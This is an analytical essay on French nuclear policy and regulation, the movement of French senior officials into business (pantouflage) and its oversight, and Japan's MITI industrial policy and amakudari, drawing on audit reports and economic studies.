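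In 2015 Parliament voted to cut nuclear power to half of France's electricity by 2025. It later postponed the deadline to 2035, and in 2023 it dropped the target. Elected politicians made each of these decisions, and by 2023 they had new worries about climate change and gas supplies, so the policy's survival through so many elections doesn't by itself show that experts were in charge.

### What the programme achieved and what it cost

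EDF built 58 light-water reactors under the programme and its follow-ups. At their height they supplied more than three-quarters of the country's electricity. *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, puts the share at 65% in 2023, when 56 of the reactors were still in use. Nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest since 1988, after EDF found corrosion in its pipes and shut many reactors for checks and repairs. Standard designs make it easier to repeat a success, but a fault in one reactor can also be present in many others.

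Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called the French programme arguably the most successful of its kind in any industrialised country. EDF built quickly, and its operating costs stayed remarkably flat. But Grubler estimated that the last reactors cost about three and a half times as much to build per unit of capacity as the first, after inflation. He described this as possible "negative learning", meaning that costs rose as the builders gained experience. France had centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, so it should have been one of the easiest places to make reactors cheaper.

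Grubler had to work from estimates. In 2012 the Cour des comptes published the actual construction costs, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to show that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase. Costs still rose over the whole programme, but they fell as EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type. They seem to have risen because EDF kept moving to bigger models and losing some of what it had learned.

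The new figures are more reliable, so the increase was probably real but much smaller than Grubler thought. Economists were still arguing about this almost forty years after Messmer's announcement. Lévêque and Escobar Rangel point out that the centralised system that let France build so fast also hid the costs from public scrutiny.

### Flamanville

EDF's newest reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, is a larger light-water type called the EPR. In 2006 EDF expected construction to cost about €3.3 billion in 2015 euros and the reactor to join the grid in 2012. It then raised the estimate nine times, to €13.2 billion in 2015 euros, and connected the reactor in December 2024. The Cour des comptes puts the full cost, including financing and other expenses, at €23.7 billion in 2023 euros. In an earlier report, the court blamed both EDF's poor organisation of the project and the government departments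 that were supposed to supervise the company.

EDF repeatedly refused to tell the court how profitable Flamanville would be. The company argued that it managed its reactors as a single fleet and that the main aims of the first EPR in France were to preserve the industry's skills and prepare for more reactors. In the 1950s the CEA had defended the cost of Marcoule in much the same way, while EDF's own engineers insisted on value for money.

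The auditors calculated that if the reactor produces 85% of its maximum output, EDF would need to sell the electricity for €122 per megawatt-hour, in 2023 euros, to earn a 4% return. Even a 2% return looks difficult at less than €90. The auditors were well placed to criticise EDF because they belong to an administrative corps with no stake in the engineers' reputation. But EDF, which is wholly owned by the state, withheld its forecasts from them, so they published the refusal alongside their own estimate.

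### Who checked safety?

From 1973 the government's nuclear safety inspectors worked inside the Industry ministry, which was home to the Corps des Mines and was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. They relied on an institute within the CEA for technical advice. The institute left the CEA in 2002 and became the IRSN, and a 2006 law turned the inspectorate into an independent authority, the ASN. Mines engineers continued to lead it. Pierre-Marie Abadie, who took over in 2024, had run energy policy at the ministry and then the state's radioactive waste agency.

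A regulator may go easy on former classmates, or on people who could influence its inspectors' next jobs, but regulators who know the industry well are also harder to fool. The overlap in personnel was closest with the CEA and with Areva, the state-controlled company that designed the EPR. A Mines engineer ran Areva from 2001 to 2011. EDF had traditionally recruited more from the Ponts.

At Flamanville, the ASN could be tough about faults it knew of, but it was slow to find some of them. In 2015 it announced that the steel in parts of the reactor vessel contained too much carbon. It eventually accepted the vessel but required EDF to replace the lid. In 2019 it refused to let EDF put off repairing eight badly made welds, and EDF's next revision added €1.5 billion to the cost and three years to the schedule. A regulator controlled by the industry would hardly have insisted on those repairs.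 But EDF had installed the vessel before the carbon problem became public, and in 2016 investigators found that the forge that made the parts had kept irregular records for decades.

Until 2025 France's nuclear safety regulator, the ASN, made the decisions, and a separate institute, the IRSN, supplied much of the expert analysis. The IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could see when the regulator had departed from them. For example, it produced two reports for the public debate on new reactors in 2022. The government proposed merging the two bodies in 2023, and the National Assembly initially refused. Parliament passed the merger in April 2024, in a law whose title refers to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. The combined authority, the ASNR, began work in January 2025.

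Supporters wanted quicker decisions and less duplication at a time when experts were scarce. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that disagreements would now stay internal. The opponents have the better argument about accountability, because members of parliament and residents can rarely assess a weld themselves, and the merger removed the outside body best equipped to warn them.

### Six more reactors

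President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2022 that France would build six reactors of a revised type, the EPR2, and perhaps eight more later. The official public debate on the first two, planned for Penly in Normandy, came afterwards. At one of its sessions, Vincent (2023), in *Présentation des travaux de la Cour des comptes*, described the energy mix as a public choice. Another magistrate of the Cour des comptes told an Assemblée nationale committee in 2026 that the auditors take such choices as given. They examine what a programme costs and leave politicians to decide whether to have one.

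In 2020 prices, the estimate for the six reactors has risen about 40%, from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion, before EDF has poured any concrete for the reactors themselves. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports the court's new figure of €84 billion in 2025 prices, though inflation can account for the difference between that and €72.8 billion. The government plans to cover 60% of the cost with a subsidised loan and to guarantee EDF a price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour. If market prices stay below €70, the court expects EDF to struggle to pay its share without more help. The first reactor will not start before 2038.

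EDF has nevertheless begun preparing the site at Penly, and in August the government authorised similar work at Gravelines, near Dunkirk. *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) reports that an expert review in October was favourable. EDF planned to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, although the court had advised waiting until the financing was secure. The financing depends on the European Commission, which has been investigating since April whether the subsidies break EU rules. La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026) reports that the Commission wants more power lines to neighbouring countries and guarantees that EDF will sell some of the new reactors' output to other companies.

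## What happens when French officials move into business?

Members of the grands corps have long run companies as well as ministries. An engineer from the Corps des Mines headed Areva for ten years, and finance inspectors often ended their careers at a bank. The French call a move from the state to a company *pantouflage*, from *pantoufle*, a slipper. *Pantoufle* is also slang for the money that graduates of the state schools owe if they leave before completing their promised years of service.

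The bill is modest, at most €22,298 for a Polytechnique graduate who entered a corps, according to the audit court's report on these moves (Cour des comptes, *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé*, 2025). Few people ever have to pay it, and in 2022 only 21 people from Polytechnique and 22 from ENA and its successor owed anything.

### Secondment, leave and resignation

An official on secondment works elsewhere with the state's agreement and remains an official. Since 2017 the corps of armament engineers has sent about ten members a year to outside posts, mainly in industry, for two or three years. These postings are meant to teach them things that the defence procurement agency can't.

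Most career officials who join a company take a form of leave called *disponibilité*. They keep their rights to promotion for up to five years. They can stay away for five years at a time and ten years in all, provided they come back for at least 18 months in between. The Inspection des finances called the 18-month rule a "major irritant" and warned that it might lead more people to resign. The foreign ministry also dislikes the rule, because 18 months is too short for a normal posting.

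Resignation ends the tie completely, and some officials who have left for good are reluctant to resign. The auditors looked at fifteen engineers whom the Corps des Mines had removed from its rolls and found that its managers had struggled to get three of them to submit the necessary request.

A right to return makes risky private jobs more attractive to officials. Suppose an official who earns €6,000 a month can earn €10,000 at a company that has an even chance of closing within two years. If the official had to resign, the extra money might not be worth the risk of unemployment at 45. If the official could take leave instead, the worst likely outcome would be a return to the old rank after two well-paid years. Members of the senior corps can rejoin their corps whenever a private job ends, and the Cour des comptes thinks this is probably one reason they take risky private jobs more readily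 than other high officials do. Japan's ministries usually place officials in companies only at retirement, so few return.

### What each side gains

Money is a stronger reason to move for senior officials than for junior ones. In 2023 the best-paid 1% of private-sector employees took home more than €9,600 a month, compared with €6,720 in the public sector. Low-paid officials earn more than people in similar private jobs, but senior officials earn less, and the gap widens with age. Some officials also reach a management post at about 40 and see little ahead of them except similar work.

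Companies get someone who knows how the state works. Most of the diplomats who leave early or in mid-career join large companies that operate internationally or in strategic industries, where they often handle relations with governments and other public bodies. Officials who return to the state may be better managers, or at least know what companies can and can't do. The state can also offer recruits a career that doesn't tie them to public pay for forty years.

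### How many officials go?

The auditors asked each senior corps how many of its members were working in the private sector on 31 December 2023. These are the figures for the corps discussed in earlier sections and two others.

| Corps | Members | In the private sector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 913 | 264 | 29% |
| Inspection des finances | 184 | 49 | 27% |
| Ponts, with water and forestry | 2,790 | 339 | 12% |
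| Armament engineers | 779 | 82 | 10.5% |
| Cour des comptes | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Conseil d'État | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Hospital directors | 2,969 | 59 | 2% |

The Cour des comptes puts the average share of senior corps members working in business at about 10% and describes the movement as limited. But nearly a third of the people it counted were hospital directors, who seldom leave for business. Without them the share is about 13%. The variation between corps also matters more than the average, because the two corps with the largest shares in business, the Mines and the Inspection des finances, are the ones closest to industry and finance.

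For ENA, the auditors relied on a 2015 survey of people who graduated between 1985 and 2009. It found that 70% had never held a post in a company, 22% had worked in one but continued their careers in the state, and 8% had left the state for good. The survey counted state-owned companies as well as private ones, so some of the 22% had never worked for a private employer.

A count of officials working in the private sector on a single day leaves out those who have already returned. The auditors estimate that about 45% of Mines engineers who moved to the private sector later returned to public work. Of the 54 people who were running ministers' private offices or serving as deputies in July 2024, about 31% had worked in the private sector at least once, although all were back in government on the day of the count.

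The auditors' count also leaves out people who have resigned, which may partly explain why it includes only 913 Mines engineers when the corps's training school reports about 1,200. A percentage also doesn't show what the jobs were, and one inspector who runs a bank may have more influence than ten in its back office.

Nobody knows how many officials across the whole public service move into business. The last official figure was 10,000 people in 2019, when a single commission still had to examine every case. A reform that year split the work among thousands of public employers, most of which keep no usable statistics.

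### What former officials do to companies

Economists have studied the effects inside companies, where they can get better data. In *Social Networks in the Boardroom*, Kramarz and Thesmar (2006) used records on the chief executives and outside directors of companies listed in Paris between 1992 and 2003. They could easily identify two networks, engineers and former senior civil servants. Most members of both had attended a couple of elite schools.

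The study first tested whether chief executives filled their boards with people from their own networks. Chief executives and directors could share a background for other reasons. A company that sells to the state might want former officials in both roles, or former officials might just make good directors. The study controlled for each company's general preference for directors from a given network, whoever was in charge, and for differences in the directors' ability. The link between the chief executive's network and the directors' remained strong. In the published version, Kramarz and Thesmar reported that the networks of former senior civil servants had the most influence on who sat on boards.

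These boards seem to have been poor supervisors. Chief executives who had been civil servants were less likely than others to leave when their companies did badly. They held more seats on other boards, and the more they held, the less profitable their own companies were. Their acquisitions created less value, and their companies made lower profits on average.

The lower profits are the weakest evidence against former officials, because these officials may have been more likely to take over companies already in difficulty, such as those the state had recently sold. But if so, their job security is more surprising. A board has good reason to replace an executive who is failing at a difficult job, unless its members are the executive's friends or expect the same leniency themselves.

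*France's elite schools and their alumni networks*, a Conversation article by researchers, reports that companies whose boards have alumni ties to the chief executive lose more of their value when the stock market falls. It also suggests that executives who don't fear for their jobs spend less on research and innovate less.

*The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz, Schoar and Thesmar, 2018) examined what politicians might gain from these relationships, using plant-level data on hiring and firing by listed French companies. Companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs in closely contested areas, especially around elections. The paper found little sign that these companies received more subsidies or tax breaks in return.

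Here the company seems to have been doing favours for politicians at its shareholders' expense, whereas critics of pantouflage usually worry that the former official will extract favours from the state. The timing makes this hard to explain as ordinary business, though a chief executive might help a politician out of friendship or a sense of public duty, without any bargain.

### The offence and the review

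The oldest safeguard is a criminal offence, *prise illégale d'intérêts*, or taking an unlawful interest, which goes back to Napoleon's penal code. A former official commits it by working for, advising or investing in a company within three years of having supervised it, negotiated a contract with it or advised on a decision about it. The ban also covers companies that share at least 30% of their capital with the one the official dealt with. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. Judges interpret the offence broadly, so even a formal sign-off on somebody else's decision can count, but convictions are extremely rare.

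Because of this risk, officials need clearance before they go. They tell their own department about the job, and in most cases it decides within two months. If the department has serious doubts, it asks an ethics adviser, and if the doubts remain, it refers the case to the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), an independent authority that also checks politicians' declarations of wealth and interests. For about 15,000 people in the most sensitive posts, including ministers' advisers, the department must send the file to the HATVP within 15 days. The move is approved if the HATVP doesn't reply within two months.

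The HATVP looks at everything the official did in the previous three years that might have affected the company. It relies mainly on written statements from the official and their managers. It asks whether the move could lead to a prosecution, and then whether it might make a reasonable person doubt the department's independence. Its answer binds the department. For three years, the official must repeat the process before each new private job.

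What an official did in a job can matter more than the job's title. HATVP's *Rapport d'activité 2025* describes a director at the Caisse des dépôts, a state financial institution, who wanted to join a consulting firm in the same group. HATVP found a criminal risk because she had represented the Caisse when it bought services from the firm, and her subordinates had signed the orders. In an earlier case, HATVP let a minister's transport adviser join a transport company that had received public subsidies, because she had played no part in awarding them.

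The authority usually approves the move with conditions. For three years, former officials generally may not contact their old department on behalf of their new employer. Ministers' advisers may not lobby their old minister or former colleagues who are still in public posts. Nobody may ever use confidential information from their old job.

### How often does the HATVP refuse?

HATVP's *Chiffres clefs 2025* reports 641 opinions for the year, more than 60% of them on moves to the private sector. The authority approved 76.6% with conditions and 20.4% without, and refused 3%.

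The refusal rate is much lower than the 7% that the Cour des comptes found for 2023, but the auditors counted only people who wanted to leave. The 2025 figures appear to include people coming into government from companies, whom the HATVP almost never turns away. In 2023 it refused 15 of the 228 officials who wanted to leave and none of those coming in, a combined refusal rate of about 4%.

Departments are usually no stricter. The finance ministries' services outside the central administration refused two of 216 requests in 2023, but the managers of the Ponts corps refused three of 16.

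The most doubtful cases may never reach the system, so low refusal rates don't prove that it is lenient. The auditors found that some officials drop their plans after talking to an ethics adviser or a manager. People who supervise a whole industry often know that they have dealt with nearly every company in it, so they don't apply. Others give up because they wrongly think they have a conflict of interest. The deterrent may be strong, but nobody has counted these people, so there is no way to check.

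The public can't easily judge the refusals either. The HATVP published nearly 200 opinions in 2025, including all those on former ministers, ministers' advisers and the president's staff who went ahead with their plans. It rarely publishes a refusal in full, to protect the person who had to give up the job, although refusals are probably the most useful opinions for working out where the limits are.

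### Who checks the conditions?

The system relies heavily on attaching conditions to departures, but almost nobody checks whether people keep to them. Departments have no power to investigate someone who has left. The HATVP can demand documents, but in 2023 it followed up only about 40 cases, with one employee coordinating the work. That year it approved 182 departures with conditions, and most of those conditions would still have been in force two years later.

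One case shows how easily an official can skip the review. A Mines engineer ignored an email asking for the paperwork and took a private job. The corps's managers found out from social media a few months later and warned that the new contract could be void. The engineer then went through the review and received conditional approval.

Contract staff are harder to track after they leave because they have no state career to return to. The foreign ministry told the auditors that very few contract staff asked for clearance before joining a company, despite many reminders. A right to return may help with enforcement, since officials on leave still want the option of going back to a state job.

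Someone who ignores the HATVP can face disciplinary action or lose up to 20% of their pension for three years. If the official's own department set the conditions, these penalties don't apply, and the department can only report a suspected crime to prosecutors. Between 2022 and 2023, the HATVP referred five people to prosecutors. In January 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down another penalty, a three-year ban on rehiring contract staff, because it applied automatically.

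The Cour des comptes recommended registers of conditions that colleagues could consult, signed promises from everyone who leaves, and systematic checks on the most senior people. It opposed close monitoring of everyone else because it would need many staff and might discourage people from moving. It also thought that former colleagues would report the most blatant cases. That is plausible when someone asks their old office for a favour, but less so if the office welcomes the contact.

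The people who check these moves often belong to the same corps as the officials who are leaving. The Corps des Mines's ethics adviser and the head of the service that manages the corps are both Mines engineers. The auditors examined 30 of the corps's departure files and found them complete and well organised, and none had ended in a refusal. The HATVP is further removed from the corps, and its members serve a single six-year term and nobody can dismiss them. But half of the twelve who sit alongside its president come from the country's highest courts, including the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes, and the president, Jean Maïa, is a member of the Conseil d'État who studied at ENA. The Cour des comptes had 30 of its own members in the private sector when it described the numbers as modest.

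### Useful experience or capture?

Defenders of pantouflage say the state needs people who understand business, and that it would recruit fewer of them if they could never leave. The CNRS, the national research centre, thinks the chance to work in a company helps it attract researchers, particularly in fields such as AI, where it often can't match private pay. Some departments in the finance ministries say the ethics rules are already making it harder to hire people from business, although the auditors couldn't measure this.

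The recruitment argument is more convincing for engineers and researchers than for finance inspectors, who learn things in office that companies would pay to know. Success in a ministry also does not guarantee success in business. The state-owned bank Crédit Lyonnais, for example, lost money under a finance inspector. If the state wants its officials to gain experience, it could use short secondments like those of the armament engineers, which have a stated purpose and an end date.

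Critics fear capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. An official who hopes for a job in banking has a reason to be lenient with banks years before applying. The review is poorly suited to catching this because it covers whether the official dealt with the company, not whether the official's decisions were too generous. Someone could be generous to a whole industry and then join a firm whose file they had never handled. The broad reading of the criminal offence makes this difficult for officials who oversee every large firm in an industry, but not for those who write the industry's general rules.

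The studies of boards measure what happened to companies after officials arrived, so they don't establish whether capture occurred. To test for it, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined an industry with those of colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed. That would require a record of who left and where they went, which the French state doesn't have for officials outside the senior corps.

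## Did Japan's economic ministries steer industry, and what did their retired officials bring to employers?

Since 2009 Japan, unlike France, has published a record of where its retiring officials go. Large companies are keenest on officials from the finance ministry and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which opened in 1949 and became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. The finance ministry controls the budget and taxes, and until the late 1990s it also supervised the banks. Japan's economy grew by around 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and many foreign observers gave MITI much of the credit, though some scholars think it deserved almost none.

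### What the ministries could give and withhold

MITI's strongest tool was the allocation of foreign currency. Under a law of December 1949, the government collected all the foreign currency that came into Japan and allocated it through a special budget. Okazaki (2017), in *Development state evolving*, explains that MITI drew up the part of this budget that covered imported goods. Approval was automatic for some goods. For the rest, which took up 70–80% of the budget in the 1950s, MITI set an amount for each product and divided it among companies. A company without an allocation could not import these goods.

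MITI could therefore protect Japanese carmakers by allocating very little currency for foreign cars, or hold down an industry's output by limiting its raw materials. Allocations were also valuable to the companies that received them, because scarce imports sold for more in Japan than they cost abroad. A company that spent $100,000 of allocated currency on materials worth $130,000 in Japan in effect received $30,000 from MITI. According to Okazaki, MITI linked allocations to how much a company exported or invested.

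The government also directed credit to favoured industries. The Japan Development Bank, founded in 1951, lent money that households had deposited in post office savings accounts. In the 1950s its new loans were larger than all the long-term loans made by private banks. From 1952, companies in certain industries could write off half the cost of new equipment in the year they installed it. This only postponed their taxes, but the delay was valuable because interest rates were about 10%.

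MITI could also help competitors form a cartel, an agreement to limit production or fix prices. Antitrust law normally banned cartels but made exceptions, for instance in a recession. Laws passed in 1978 and 1983 let companies in depressed industries jointly scrap equipment if MITI approved the plan.

In its everyday work, MITI relied on informal requests, known as administrative guidance. An official might ask a company to produce less steel. The company could refuse, but it might soon need an import licence from the same ministry. The main factual question in the dispute over MITI's influence is whether it could use powers such as licensing to enforce its requests.

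### Sumitomo Metals defies the ministry

In 1965, with demand for steel falling, the presidents of Japan's six big steelmakers agreed to hold production to 90% of its level in the six months to March. A private agreement could have led to prosecution and wouldn't have bound anyone, so they asked MITI to endorse it. Sumitomo Metals, which had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, wanted the limits to cover only steel sold in Japan. In November it announced it would stop cooperating.

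MITI's top official, Sahashi Shigeru, said the ministry would restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces. Sumitomo threatened to sue. According to most English-language histories, the company then gave in.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, checked the newspapers of the time and found a different outcome. MITI continued to allot Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its share of the cartel's output. Sumitomo wanted to produce about 10% more than its share, and its two months' reserve of coal would have covered the extra production for about 20 months. MITI would have had to withhold a third of Sumitomo's coal to use up the reserve in six months.

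In January 1966 MITI agreed to leave exports out of the limits. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the previous quarter. The industry did not count the 55,000 tons that Sumitomo had exported, and deducted the other 33,000 from the company's next quota. That August, Sumitomo said it would not follow the limits into October even if the other companies did, and MITI ended them within days.

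Miwa and Ramseyer count this as a victory for Sumitomo. The company did win on the main issue, although it had to accept a domestic quota for a few months and make up for part of its excess. They also point out that MITI was enforcing the other steelmakers' plan, so the episode is poor evidence of officials directing an industry. In the same period, the oil refiner Idemitsu rejected its industry's cartel. MITI pleaded with Idemitsu but never threatened it, and dropped the production limits in 1966.

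### Plastics, computers and an airliner

Companies could also follow MITI's rules and still defeat their purpose. MITI wanted a few large producers of ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, so it set a minimum size for new plants. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes how the minimum rose from 40,000 tons a year in 1960 to 300,000 in 1967. MITI and the established producers expected this to deter newcomers. Instead, newcomers planned enormous plants, and MITI had little reason to refuse those that met its standard. One company had earlier got round the rules by building a small ethylene unit with oversized equipment for the later stages, then asking permission to enlarge the first part to match. By the 1970s the industry had far too much capacity. Over-optimistic demand forecasts, which MITI and the companies shared, made this worse.

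In 1960 MITI proposed a single state-sponsored company to make all of Japan's computers. The manufacturers objected, and the finance ministry was reluctant to pay for several companies. MITI settled for subsidising joint research and setting up a rental company. Seven manufacturers owned the rental company, which bought their computers and leased them to customers. They had to buy back machines when the leases ended, so they still lost money on bad ones. Shimamoto thinks the industry succeeded because this compromise left the manufacturers competing with one another. They also benefited because MITI got IBM to put off making computers in Japan and obstructed imports of IBM's most popular model.

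MITI did get a single company for aircraft. The company was founded in 1959 with public and private money, and it designed and sold the YS-11, Japan's first postwar airliner. Six manufacturers built the parts, and the company paid them their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. By the 1969 financial year the company's losses exceeded its capital by ¥8.6 billion, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the year after.

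### Did Japan have an industrial policy?

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the classic account of MITI's power in his 1982 book *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*. He called Japan a "developmental state", in which officials decide which industries the country needs and guide private companies into them. He thought officials made the real decisions, though politicians were formally in charge. He considered the foreign currency law MITI's most important means of control.

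Miwa and Ramseyer say the government never tried this policy. In their account, Japanese voters kept electing a conservative party over socialists and communists who promised planning, and the conservatives gave officials few powers to plan with. Politicians passed off ordinary favours to their supporters as far-sighted strategy, and Marxist academics, who were inclined to believe in planning, repeated the story.

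Their evidence on particular tools is better than their argument about voters, who could easily have wanted both private enterprise and protection from foreign competition. In the 1960s, more than a third of the development bank's lending went to shipping companies. Yet Sanko Steamship, the industry's fastest-growing company, had refused government loans since the mid-1950s because of the conditions attached. It went bankrupt in 1985. Scholars often cite cotton spinning as a case of MITI rewarding obedient companies with currency, but the ministry had to allocate the currency by each company's registered spindles. Companies resold raw cotton, and hundreds of small spinners used unregistered spindles, producing nearly 15% of the industry's output by 1961.

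The courts also limited what MITI could do. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that MITI had acted illegally by refusing to let a group send equipment to trade fairs in China. MITI had been enforcing an American-led embargo, but the law let it consider only direct economic effects. In 1980 another court convicted oil companies of price-fixing even though MITI had helped to run their cartel, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984. But companies in 1955 could not have relied on any of these rulings, so the rulings are weak evidence of how much companies feared MITI when its powers were greatest.

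Okazaki takes a middle position and argues that MITI did have a policy, which did some good, partly because others stopped the ministry from going too far. In 1963 MITI proposed a law to help it merge companies in the car industry and several other industries. The finance ministry, the financial world and the largest opposition party did not support the bill, and it failed in parliament. MITI also tried to keep coal production at 55 million tons a year and restricted oil-fired boilers, although oil had become much cheaper. Companies that used coal complained, and the International Monetary Fund pressed Japan to open its markets. MITI accepted the decline of coal mining only in 1967, which Okazaki thinks was too late.

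Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, tested whether government support went where Johnson's theory predicted. A government choosing future champions should favour fast-growing industries and those with increasing returns to scale, where larger factories are more efficient. They found that a disproportionate share of support went to slow-growing industries and those with decreasing returns to scale, and they found no evidence that it raised productivity.

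This is strong evidence against the idea that MITI mainly backed winners. It is weaker evidence that support did no good, because an industry may get help when it is already in trouble. A later test favoured MITI. In *Industrial Policy in Japan*, Okazaki compared 120 manufacturing industries between 1980 and 1986 and found that profitability and productivity improved more in the 26 that qualified for help under the 1983 law on scrapping equipment. But the government had picked those 26 because they were depressed, and some would probably have recovered anyway.

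The timing of the evidence explains part of the disagreement. Japan raised the unrestricted share of its imports from 44% in 1960 to 92% by 1963, and it abolished the foreign currency budget in April 1964. By the time Sumitomo defied MITI, the ministry had therefore lost most of its control over foreign currency, which had been its strongest means of pressure. Johnson's account fits the car industry of the 1950s much better. MITI restricted foreign investment in carmaking in 1952, and in 1954 the government cut the currency available for foreign cars. Car imports fell sharply and stayed low. The protection lasted until October 1965, by which time Japan was exporting cars. Nobody can say how Toyota or Nissan would have done without it, but the government did try to steer the industry.

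The accounts conflict over how MITI treated individual companies in the 1950s. Miwa and Ramseyer know of no case before 1965 in which it used its currency powers to enforce an unrelated policy, whereas Okazaki says it rewarded exports and investment. Records of what each company received, and what it had done beforehand, would best settle this. The evidence so far suggests that MITI was good at keeping foreign products out but could not reliably control how much Japanese companies produced or how many of them there were.

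### Why officials needed a second career

MITI's officials often left in their fifties. Jones, in *The Influence of Amakudari on the Japanese Legal System*, describes how a ministry's elite recruits, many of them from the University of Tokyo, rise together in rank and pay for years until senior posts begin to run out. Only one person from each year's intake can become vice-minister, the ministry's top official. By custom, members of the same intake shouldn't give one another orders, and dismissing an official is almost impossible, so the easiest solution is to find good jobs elsewhere for those who miss out.

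The Japanese use the term amakudari, or "descent from heaven", for retired officials taking jobs in companies, public corporations and nonprofit organisations. Some officials held a series of such jobs and collected a retirement payment from each.

The jobs that officials take after retirement are partly delayed pay. One estimate put officials' salaries in 1989 at 11% below the average national wage, although many of them could have earned far more in business. A ministry also has a reason to place everyone. A 22-year-old recruit can't know whether she will be the one person in an intake of 20 who reaches the top, so the promise of a good second career would be worth little to her if it applied only to that person. Ministries also had to find jobs for officials who had passed only the lower-level examinations, because companies seldom sought them out.

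The most senior officials could get top jobs after retiring. In 2015 the president and chairman of the Bank of Yokohama, one of Japan's largest regional banks, were both former senior finance ministry officials. Another of its ten directors had spent 25 years at MITI.

### Where officials went after 2009

A 2008 reform banned ministries from arranging jobs for their officials. It also barred serving officials from seeking work at companies they dealt with, and former officials from asking their old offices for favours. The government set up a commission to enforce the rules and began publishing the first jobs officials took after leaving.

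In *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door*, Incerti (2025) used these records to study every first placement between 2009 and 2019. Of about 12,400 officials, 6,126 joined companies, 5,301 joined nonprofits and 1,013 joined public corporations. Earlier research had concentrated on big business, but slightly more than half of these officials joined nonprofits or public corporations.

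Among retired vice-ministers and assistant vice-ministers, 51% joined companies listed on the stock market, compared with 31% of lower-ranking officials. The finance ministry placed 59% of its retirees in listed companies, while the health and labour ministry placed 72% of its retirees in nonprofits, many of which rely largely on government money.

### What employers gained

Incerti first looked at government loans. Companies that hire former officials are usually bigger, older and less profitable than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Incerti matched each one with similar companies that had not hired former officials, then compared how their loans changed. For example, if a hiring company's loans rose by ¥5 billion while those of its matches rose by ¥2 billion, the estimated effect would be ¥3 billion.

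Incerti found an effect of about that size two to three years after a hire, but it had disappeared by the fifth year. Hires from METI and the finance ministry accounted for the effect, while hires from other ministries made no apparent difference. Loans from private lenders may have fallen slightly, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

The result is weaker under stricter matching. When Incerti required companies to resemble each other for two years before the hire, the pattern looked similar, but there were fewer matches and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect for METI and finance ministry officials was still significant in the year of the hire, though not afterwards. With three years of matching, even that result was borderline. A company planning a big expansion might seek both a loan and a well-connected adviser, so the two could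 come in the same year even if the adviser did nothing to get the loan.

Investors seemed to think some of these officials were valuable. Incerti examined 47 announcements in Japan's main business newspaper that a company had hired a very senior official. On the day of the report, the company's share price rose by about 1.2% more than the market would predict, although the true effect could have been zero. The rise was about 2.2% for the 25 announcements of advisers, managers and executives, and close to zero for the 19 of board directors. With so few announcements in each group, a few unusual days could have affected the results. Perhaps investors valued access to a ministry but did not expect a retired official to supervise the company well, which would fit the findings on French boards.

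The nonprofit study used about 25,000 government contracts and subsidies. When a nonprofit had former officials among its directors, the contracts it negotiated without competitive bidding were worth roughly ¥50 million more. Incerti found no effect when looking only at officials' first jobs after leaving government. This may be because officials must wait two years before joining an organisation they dealt with directly, so the best-connected may arrive later, from another job.

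Incerti also checked the contract prices against Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Accountants use it to look for invented or manipulated figures. Prices in competitively bid contracts followed the pattern closely, but prices in contracts negotiated with nonprofits that employed former officials did not. The deviation is a reason to audit the negotiated contracts, but it doesn't prove price-fixing, since standard fees or spending limits can also make some first digits unusually common.

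The nonprofit findings are the most troubling, because ministries seem to have been paying for jobs that companies would not have offered. The Japan Forest Foundation hired 41 officials from the agriculture ministry over the period and received 305 contracts from it, worth more than ¥2.5 billion. A ministry that relies on a contractor to employ its retirees has little reason to negotiate hard with it, although the foundation may have done useful work and people who know forestry are obvious recruits.

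### Were retired officials keeping watch on weak banks?

At least in banking, amakudari may have been a form of supervision. The finance ministry and the central bank may have sent retired officials to badly run banks to monitor them. If so, former officials would be linked to poor results because the banks were already badly run when the officials arrived.

*Monitoring the Monitors* tested this idea with data on private banks. Retired officials tended to join unprofitable ones, as the theory predicts. But lending to risky industries then grew, which is the opposite of what a supervisor should want.

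Asano and Eto suggested how hiring former regulators could make banks less safe. In their model, depositors can't tell which banks are sound, so they trust a bank more if it employs a former regulator. Banks therefore want to hire one, and the regulator may relax its rules to create more such jobs. They also describe a real case. In the 1970s banks set up specialised companies to make home loans. These companies moved into riskier property lending in the 1980s and collapsed after prices fell in the early 1990s, and the government had to use taxpayers' money to clean up. All but one of the companies' presidents had come from the finance ministry.

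### The education ministry breaks the rules

In 2017 the commission created by the 2008 reform caught the education ministry systematically finding jobs for its officials. *Ending "Amakudari" Descent from Heaven at Last?* (2017) reports that the ministry committed 62 illegal acts and that 43 officials were disciplined. The vice-minister resigned. Forty of the cases involved Shimanuki Kazuo, a former member of the ministry's personnel division, who continued to match departing officials with universities, foundations and companies after he retired in 2009. In other cases the personnel division arranged the jobs itself.

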